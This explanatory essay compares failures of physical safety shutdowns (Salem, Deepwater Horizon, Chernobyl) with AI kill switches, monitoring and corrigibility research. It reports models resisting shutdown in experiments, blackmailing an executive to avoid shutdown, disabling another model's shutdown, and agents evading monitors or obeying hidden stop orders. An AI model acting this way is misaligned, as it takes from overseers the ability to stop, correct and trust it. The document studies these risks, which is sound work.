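The averages don't show how reliability falls over time. Under the monthly test alone, the device is very reliable at first, but by the end of the fifth year it would fail roughly one time in seven. If the owner replaced it after three years, the monthly test would be slightly better than the yearly one. Coverage is also the hardest of these numbers to know, because any list of possible faults leaves out the ones nobody has thought of.

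### Salem's trip breakers

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, electricity held the control rods above the core of Unit 1. The current passed through two circuit breakers in series. If either one opened, the rods would fall into the core and stop the reaction.

On 22 February 1983, while operators were starting up the reactor, the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator shut down the reactor by hand about three seconds later. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators then focused on the manual shutdown and missed the breaker failure. On 25 February both breakers failed again, and an operator stopped the reactor 25 seconds later. A review established only after this second failure that the breakers had also failed the first time.

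The manual control worked because each breaker had two release devices. An undervoltage device opened the breaker when it lost current, and a shunt coil opened it when it received current. The manual control operated both devices, but the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage device, whose latch had jammed in both breakers. Anyone testing with the manual control would have seen the breakers open and could have concluded that the automatic shutdown worked too.

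The regulator closed this gap in coverage with NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), dated the day of the second failure. Plants with the same type of breaker had to test the undervoltage device separately within 24 hours, unless they had done so in the previous five days. Engineers later connected the automatic signal to the shunt coils as well.

Earlier tests had found the fault. A breaker at the H. B. Robinson plant stuck during a routine test in December 1973, and the manufacturer, Westinghouse, blamed friction in the undervoltage device. It recommended cleaning and light lubrication, initially every six months. Single breakers later failed at Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island and St. Lucie. At Salem itself, one failed a test on 20 August 1982, as NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* records, and another failure followed at Unit 2 on 6 January 1983, on a signal from the protection system.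 Staff then serviced Unit 1's breakers, but an NRC evaluation found that the work orders had classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it needed no quality review. Both breakers were stuck at most seven weeks later.

Plant staff at Salem should have worried more than they did each time a single breaker stuck. They may have been reassured that only one had failed, but both breakers had the same design and maintenance, so whatever jammed one might also have been jamming the other. Engineers call the failure of both from a shared cause a *common-cause failure*. Suppose each breaker develops 0.1 faults a year and someone tests both completely once a year. Two unrelated faults will then disable the pair only about 0.3 percent of the time. If just one fault in ten strikes both breakers together, those shared faults alone will disable the pair 0.5 percent of the time, more than unrelated faults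 do.

The NRC analysis put the combined chance of core damage from the two events at about 1 in 200. That may be too high, because the reactor was running at most at 20 percent of full power, and the analysts used a model with more demanding conditions.

Another NRC document on trip breakers describes how engineers used recorded failure rates and a target for how often the protection system could be out of action to calculate how often to test. The previous rule had required a test in the seven days before each startup, so a reactor that ran for a year without stopping could go a year without a test.

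### The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven people. A *blowout preventer*, a tall stack of valves, sat on the well about 1,500 metres below the rig. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well. If the preventer lost electricity, hydraulic pressure and communications with the rig, an automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the blades.

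The deadman had two control units, and either could operate it alone. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2014 that a wiring mistake had disabled one unit by draining a battery. A wiring mistake in the other unit set two electrical coils against each other, but that unit also had a flat battery, which probably switched off one coil and let the other work. The board concluded that the blades had probably closed on the night of the explosion because the second unit's flat battery counteracted its wiring mistake.

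Investigators for the federal government had earlier concluded that the blades most likely closed two days later, when an underwater robot triggered them. On either account, the pipe had buckled and was pressed to one side, so the blades could not cut it cleanly and seal the well, which leaked oil for 87 days.

The preventer had passed its routine tests that month. In those tests the crew closed valves and checked that they held pressure. They did not cut any pipe, because that would have ruined it, and they did not test the deadman on the seabed. The tests were therefore unlikely to reveal the flat batteries and could not show whether the blades would cut a bent pipe.

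The industry already had reason to doubt the blades. In 2002 the consultancy West Engineering Services studied shear rams on fourteen rigs for the offshore regulator. Seven of the rigs had not tested whether their rams could cut pipe, and the rams failed the test on two of the seven that had.

The formula λ × T / 2 counts only faults that build up while the mechanism waits, so it leaves out faults like the buckled pipe. The blowout itself seems to have buckled the pipe, creating a condition that the blades could not handle. Even a perfect test in a calm well that morning would not have revealed this fault.

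### Chernobyl's emergency button

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's Unit 4 pressed the emergency button to send the control rods into the core. The button worked as designed, but it made the emergency worse. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons, which slows the reaction, and a length of graphite hung below it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with more than a metre of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core grew stronger for a few seconds.

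The effect was small when many rods were already partly in the core. That night the operators had raised almost all of them, so graphite displaced water in most of the channels at the same time. The power surged within seconds, and the reactor exploded. Boiling in the cooling water also contributed, because it strengthens the reaction in this type of reactor, and people still dispute why the operators pressed the shutdown button when they did. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the UN's nuclear agency, concluded in 1992 that the shutdown attempt may well have been the decisive factor.

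Physicists had measured the effect in 1983, during startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4. The designers told other plants about it and said they would change the rods, but they had not done so by 1986. According to the advisory group, people apparently believed the conditions that would make the effect dangerous would never arise.

The tests in 1983 therefore had the coverage that the Deepwater Horizon's tests lacked. But the formula assumes that a fault is gone once a test has found it. This fault was still there more than two years later, and the operators who pressed the button did not know about it.

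### Where people can stop an AI model

An AI model has nothing like Salem's pair of breakers. Axios pointed out that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Stan (2026) adds in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that large models run in data centres around the world, built to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of those centres. Engineers have worked for decades to prevent outages in such services, and that work also makes the services harder to shut down deliberately.

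Feldgoise and colleagues divide the possible stops into levels, from the chips and buildings that run a model to the networks and software that let it act. Each level offers narrow and broad stops. On the network, an operator can block one address or cut the connections between many addresses. In a data centre, someone can disconnect a single chip or the whole building.

Companies have begun to sell stops of this kind. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software firm MuleSoft, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with valid authorisation. Such a chip would stop when its licence ran out, so nobody would have to reach it in an emergency. Versions of the technology exist, but the think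 tank considers them too weak to withstand a sophisticated attack.

Narrow stops are much easier to test than broad ones. A company can routinely cut off one agent as a test, but few would disconnect a data centre that is serving customers just to test the stop. The broadest stops, which people would need in the worst emergencies, will probably get the fewest and least complete tests.

The faults also have different causes. Salem's latches jammed from dirt and friction, and the time since the last test is a reasonable guide to when that will happen. Software faults mostly come from changes, so a switch that worked on Monday may miss a new kind of job that engineers add on Tuesday. For an AI system, the number of changes since the last test may matter more than the number of months. Stan reports that California's executive order of September 2026 directs officials to check regularly that a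 future kill switch works.

Someone, or a monitoring system, also has to notice the danger before the switch can be used. Anthropic tested its monitoring for sabotage, described in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. Running the same monitor more often might catch more of the other twelve, but it would do little about the 20 it always missed. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test and has since released stronger models, so the results don't estimate how many real incidents its monitors miss today. They show the same limit as the 70 percent test. METR's evaluators found further weaknesses in three weeks of attacking the system, and Anthropic has patched some of them.

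### OpenAI's Control Room

Control Room is OpenAI's most detailed public answer to the problem of stopping a model quickly. It is a central system that tracks the work models do across the company's research computers, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work.
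2. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or orders a pause, depending on how serious the risk is.
3. For a pause, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks for more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

The refusal can take up to 35 seconds because the permission check relies on stored answers that take time to update. OpenAI is trying to make the refusal immediate.

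Control Room is also *fail closed*, meaning that a fault in the stop system halts the activity. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. An ordinary off switch is weaker in this respect because the activity carries on if the switch breaks.

Salem's breakers were also fail-closed, because a power cut would have dropped the rods. That protected the plant against a loss of electricity but not against a jammed latch. Control Room's design similarly protects against its own breakdown, but if a monitor misses a problem, Control Room receives no order and the job keeps its permission. The design also can't undo what a model did before the stop.

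Because the design fails closed, a fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. If that happened often, researchers would start asking for exceptions, and each exception would reduce the protection. OpenAI therefore has to make Control Room very reliable if it wants to keep the fail-closed rule.

OpenAI says that Control Room connects every research job that runs a model. The fail-closed rule covers all research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research, according to 凤凰网. Services for the public, such as ChatGPT, use a different, more centralised system with its own emergency procedures, so a successful test of Control Room would not be evidence that OpenAI could shut down ChatGPT.

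The 35-second limit starts only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene, so it excludes any delay before that decision. Stan reports that in the slow manual stop of 20 September, the alert came about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through to an outside chatbot.

If the monitor had sent an order straight to a working Control Room, the episode would have lasted about 13 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. If staff had needed to decide first, the stop could have taken much longer, even under the company's 30-minute rule for severe alarms. In a case like this, OpenAI would gain more from noticing the problem a few minutes sooner than from removing the 35-second delay.

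### Cutting the electricity

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. People who worry about software switches often suggest turning off the power, but the paper puts this last on a ladder of six steps because it is the least precise and the most costly.

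| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has access that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer does not control |
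| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Many private companies have to act, under legal powers that are untested or a poor fit |
| 6. Cut the power from the grid | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

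Colgan and colleagues base their argument on a moderately dangerous agent rather than a threat to civilisation, in which officials might quickly ignore the legal obstacles. In their hypothetical case, a medium-sized firm has built the agent on a licensed model and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and begins to extract payments, while the firm's own records show nothing unusual. The developer of the original model controls neither the firm's version nor the machines that run it. Officials would know what they wanted to stop but would still have to do it legally.

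The report identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. One is that nobody can find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped system could be in many more places than the few giant sites that could have trained it, and those places are smaller and less conspicuous. Another is backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Generators run out of fuel without new deliveries, so a power cut might still stop the system eventually, but that is not much use against an agent that is already breaking into hospitals. The report also describes legal and institutional uncertainties that could delay the order.

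If private companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the most realistic route to a shutdown and the grid is "at best a weak backstop". They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. That criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act fairly well, because the Act gives no clear power over cloud providers and network operators.

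Their analysis covers only American authorities and systems that cannot quickly move elsewhere. They think cutting the power would probably not work at all if an agent could restart on other machines faster than officials could find it and issue an order.

Colgan and colleagues warn that the six steps may not fail independently. The earlier steps could fail because the developer is unwilling to act, because it is unable to, because the system has compromised its controls, or because people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. A capable AI system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. If each step failed independently one time in four, all six would fail together in only about one in 4,000 emergencies. That estimate would badly understate the danger if the failures shared a cause.

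## Why an AI system might resist being stopped

Unlike a jammed breaker, a capable AI system might deceive or pressure the people trying to stop it. Some researchers worry about this because a system pursuing a goal usually achieves less of it once somebody switches it off, which gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown. They don't assume that the system would fear death or hate anyone.

An AI system that kept running after a stop order would be disobeying it. If the system instead stopped and then persuaded its operators to switch it back on, it would have caused a first-use collapse through its own pressure rather than pressure from staff or investors.

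### The argument from goals

The argument has four premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by how much it expects them to advance some goal.
2. It will usually achieve less of that goal if people stop it.
3. It can affect whether people stop it, and it has enough understanding to work this out.
4. Nothing else in its goals or training outweighs the benefit of carrying on.

If all four are true, the system has a reason to prevent the stop. In this literature, a system "prefers" or "wants" an outcome if it tends to pick actions that lead to it, whether or not it has feelings.

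An AI system might resist being stopped even if its goal is mundane, because being shut down can prevent it from achieving that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An ordinary program shuts down without trouble because it contains no representation of the off switch. According to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the problem appears only when a system can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code, manipulating its programmers or building helpers that have no off switch.

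Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that some of them may give it reason not to resist. Staying switched on might help with one goal and hurt the rest. A system about to cause a catastrophe would often undermine its other goals too.

Some researchers have tried to show that most possible goals favour resisting shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses an example by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. Only the rooms leave it further choices. If, for example, the rooms contain nine possible outcomes and the agent is equally likely to favour shutdown or any one of the nine, it will favour shutdown only one time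 in ten.

Developers train their systems, though, rather than picking goals at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents by assuming that all goals that fit the training perfectly are equally likely. Thorstad rejects this assumption because trained models carry over what they have learned. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one, and a model that has learned to honour requests to stop should usually honour unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the goals are equally likely, but it makes resistance depend on how well the training worked, which cannot be settled by the mathematics.

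### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues, who gave the word "corrigible" its technical meaning, say a corrigible system should accept correction and shutdown, and preferably help its programmers alter it or switch it off. It should not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should repair it or at least report the fault. It should also preserve these properties when it changes itself or builds other systems.

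They then studied a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent's goals should make it meet five requirements:

- It shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
- It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it does its normal job.

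An obvious design for an agent with a stop button gives it one score for doing its job if nobody presses the button, and another for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose doing the job earns 10 points, shutting down earns 4, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. The agent expects 7 points. If it can make sure that nobody presses the button by giving up 1 point, it ends up with 9, so it prevents the press.

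Raising the score for shutting down to 16 creates the opposite problem. The agent's expected score is now 13, but it can get 15 by giving up 1 point to make sure that somebody presses the button. It might deliberately do something harmful to alarm people into pressing it. The agent gains nothing by interfering when both scores are 10, but keeping them equal is hard as its prospects change.

A designer could instead penalise deception and tampering. Soares and colleagues think this mainly gives the agent a reason to look for kinds of interference that the penalty does not cover. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

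### Paying the agent for its lost work

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of betrayal. A clever enough system would only need to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to do so.

In Soares and colleagues' version, an agent that shuts down on command receives a correction that brings its expected score up or down to what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. If its prospects without a press improve, the correction rises by the same amount. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up any of its score to make a press more or less likely.

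But the agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button takes a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown, because the compensation makes up for whatever it loses if the button is pressed.

The other failure is that an agent may cause its own shutdown when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so an agent that considers only the unpressed cases expects 10. Its compensation for shutting down is also 10, so it builds the arm, even though this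 does nothing for the people it works for. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An agent that can't reach its button might do damage after every bad outcome so that somebody else presses it.

Some forms of compensation still leave the agent with a reason to avoid being stopped. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that compensates the agent only for what it could still have earned from the moment it reaches the button. Such an agent can gain by avoiding places where people might press the button, or by turning itself into an agent without one.

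Better reasoning about cause and effect might prevent the trick with the coin. The building site is a harder problem because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. Keeping every machine stoppable takes time away from the job, and somebody has to decide how much time is too much. An agent that put stoppability above everything else might spend all day checking its machines. It is also unclear what a building machine should do when told to shut down, since dropping a half-lifted beam would be unsafe.

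*Human Control* (2023) reports that no algorithm developed by then met all of Soares and colleagues' criteria, although a refinement called causal indifference gives the agent a reason to keep its helpers stoppable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to convert any goal into one that meets all the criteria except the one about helpers, and adds an extension for that criterion.

### The off-switch game

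Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the machine a positive reason to accept the switch. In their game, a robot considering an action can bypass the human and act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Unlike the holder and target in the earlier game, both players want what is best for the human, but the robot isn't sure what that is.

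Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who makes no mistakes allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the off switch enabled, because the human's decision depends on information the robot lacks.

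Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting beats acting at once only if e, the human's error rate, is below 0.4. If the human is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the robot does better to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

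The main objection is that the robot has less reason to wait as it becomes surer of its own estimate. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, waiting for a human who makes no mistakes is worth 10 × (1 − p) more than acting at once.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
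|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot waits only if it thinks the human would be wrong less often than the robot would. When the robot is 99 percent confident, a loss of just 0.2 from the delay would make it act without waiting, even if the human were never wrong.

This may be acceptable if the confidence is justified, since a robot that is right 99 times in 100 would gain little from an error-prone supervisor. The danger is misplaced confidence. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action being good, but the true figure is 0.6 and the human errs 5 percent of the time, the robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it acts. The true values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for waiting. The robot would therefore bypass the off switch when it is confidently wrong,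 which is when people most need the switch.

Designers can't prevent a robot from resisting shutdown by making it doubt everything, because a robot that is too unsure will do little useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn more only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information could disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

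Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection, that a system can be uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and it does not know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will learn which drug people respond to, but it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop the drugging. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the related point that the off-switch result applies to a machine that already aims at what is good for the human, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

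### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human may not be worth waiting for. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has been handed is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

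| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person has to decide without knowing which code it is. The person refuses on version 1.0, where the code does harm on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it does good on average. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code brings 3 or −1. New code brings 0 on version 1.0, where the person refuses, and 5 on version 2.0, where the person agrees. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the person about half the time, although both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

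The assistant could tell the person which code it has, and then it could always defer without making the outcome worse. But full explanations take time, and a machine that works much faster than its supervisors may have far more information than it can pass on. Garber and colleagues found that in some games the machine defers less when the human gets more information, or when the two can exchange a limited message.

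A designer could forbid the assistant to act alone and accept the loss of 0.75, which seems reasonable in exchange for a working switch. But training that rewards only good results would push the assistant to sometimes act alone, because doing so gets better results on average.

### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues showed that particular scoring schemes fail. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked more broadly which kinds of agent would have this problem. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems that suggest why such an agent is difficult to build.

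Thornley's agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. He assumes that the agent plans ahead, has consistent preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself. The first theorem is that such an agent will reliably make a press less likely if it prefers what it would get without one, and more likely if it prefers what it would get after one.

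An agent with no preference between being shut down and continuing to run would have no reason to tamper with its shutdown button. But this indifference is hard to maintain, because a useful agent has to tell better results from worse ones. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and working one more day to collect 5 coins. If the day's work becomes worth 6 coins and the agent can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it must now prefer the extra day to shutting down, so it has a reason to interfere with the button.

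An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* describes a trade-off in which more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the shutdown button. An agent that earns one coin a day and cares only about tomorrow would give up at most one coin to keep running. An agent that cares equally about every day of the next year would give up as many as 365. Developers want agents that can finish long projects, so they have reason to build patient ones.

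Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it describes the situation people worry about. A dog that wants to keep something disgusting in its mouth may still drop it when told to, because the command changes its preference. Similarly, an agent that has just received an urgent request to stop has learned that someone thinks it is about to do harm. If it cares at all about what people want, it will not treat obeying and disobeying as equally good ways to reach the same result, which Thornley's assumption about tampering requires it to do.

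Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that nobody would need to train that dislike unless the agent were already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Thorstad's objection works only for agents that care about what people want, so both could be right about different machines. A stop authority has to work on badly trained systems too, so it can't rely on the target's good intentions.

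### Agents that do not compare long runs with short ones

Thornley's solution is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. People's preferences have gaps like this. Someone torn between becoming a nurse or a carpenter will probably still be torn if the carpenter's wage rises by a pound a week. If they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra pound would have made them choose carpentry.

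Thornley's agent tries to do well however long it runs, but has no preference about how long that is. For example, it would prefer 6 coins to 5 over the same period, but would have no preference between getting either amount and shutting down earlier. Thornley calls this rule Preferences Only between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible course of events. He calls the general method "constructive decision theory", in which engineers use simple formal conditions from philosophy and economics to design and train agents (Thornley, 2025).

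Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested the idea in a 2026 study that Thorstad describes. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that made the game last longer. The training reduced an agent's reward if it kept choosing games of the same length. The researchers scored *neutrality* by how evenly the agent spread its choices across the possible lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split about 0.47 and always choosing the same length 0. They scored *usefulness* by the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length of the game. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

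Thorstad objects that neutral agents leave many coins uncollected. If the short game offers one coin and the long game ten, an ordinary agent always presses the button to lengthen the game and collects ten. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5, yet its usefulness score is perfect because that score never compares a short game with a long one. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

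This drawback matters most when staying switched on is part of the agent's job, as it would be for a robot that has to recharge itself, and less when people decide how long the agent runs. Helpers are also less of a problem than they were for Armstrong's method, at least if the agent makes them by copying itself, because the copies would have the same gap in their preferences. But success on a small grid is weak evidence of how an AI agent that writes software for hours would behave.

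A rival proposal gives the AI system shutdown as its goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson argue that such a system would work like a tripwire, because if it found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had already identified the danger that it might threaten people to make them shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson think this is less serious than it sounds. Perez points out that a similar scheme by Vincent Conitzer works only if developers stop building stronger AI once a system has shut itself down.

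### Palisade's experiments and Google DeepMind's reply

Unlike the agents in these theories, language models do not have a neat list of preferences, so researchers have to test how they behave. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models maths problems to solve. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and kept answering problems. They ran over 100,000 trials.

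According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time when they had not been told to allow it. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when it was told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 percent when it was told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction."

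Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* differs on Grok 4, reporting that stricter wording raised its resistance from 93 to 97 percent. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. Perez reports that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for developers, who would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

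Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. Gemini had orders to finish the maths and also orders to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, and it did not know which came first. They ran 1,000 trials with each wording:

| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
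|---|---|
| Finish the maths tasks | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and you will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the 7 percent does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93 percent of trials. The clearest wording also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 trials each. When the shutdown order came after the maths was finished, all three models obeyed every time. The threat to wipe and replace them made no difference, though it should have if they had been trying to survive.

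A critic replied in the discussion below the post that the theory predicts machines will resist shutdown precisely because it would leave their work unfinished. In the critic's view, the models inferred that a shutdown would stop them from finishing but gave priority to explicit instructions. Developers can write an instruction against resisting shutdown, but they cannot list every other harmful shortcut that might help with a task. One of the researchers answered that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is much narrower than a general tendency to avoid shutdown, and that the experiment gave no good evidence of the general tendency.

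The two sides agree on what the models did, and the researcher seems right about what this experiment shows about motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise cautions that a model's choice to keep running in its tests does not by itself show a desire to survive. For someone trying to stop a machine, the motive matters mainly because it affects the remedy. Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding, but the operator must write them before the emergency.

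### Blackmail, loyalty to other models and ordinary work

A 2025 Anthropic study put models under more pressure. Models working for a fictional company read emails showing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Perez reports that five leading models blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs. The scenario gave them a strong motive and an easy means of blackmail, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real workplace. Perez also describes a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, where models resisted shutdown in about 16 percent of cases, making it one of the least common kinds of misbehaviour.

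In 2026, researchers again disagreed about the effect of prompt wording. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming for self-preservation once it removed language stressing the importance of the goal. Such language is very rare in business prompts. Dawn Song, whose team at Berkeley and Santa Cruz had seen models protect *other* models from shutdown, said that her team's prompts contained no such language. In one of those experiments, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model with which it had a friendly history. Stressing the goal therefore can't explain every result, although it is unclear how often a model in ordinary use would have to choose whether to protect another model.

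In another recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) inserted an order to stop into records of AI agents working on ordinary software tasks. It used 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the order, ten points in each record and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The wordings ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The agent could ask for a check of the order's digital signature to confirm that the order came from the authorised operator.

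With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' sessions. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between models and conditions. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results and those of a separate experiment, in which the researchers hid an unauthorised order to stop inside a file or query result that the agent was reading. Agents in that experiment had no signature check and should have ignored the order.

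| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

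Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the stop orders when it could not check who had sent them, and none when it could. That looks like sensible caution, since an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Perez describes a real case in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A signature check lets a developer ask an agent to obey the right person without also making it obey impostors.

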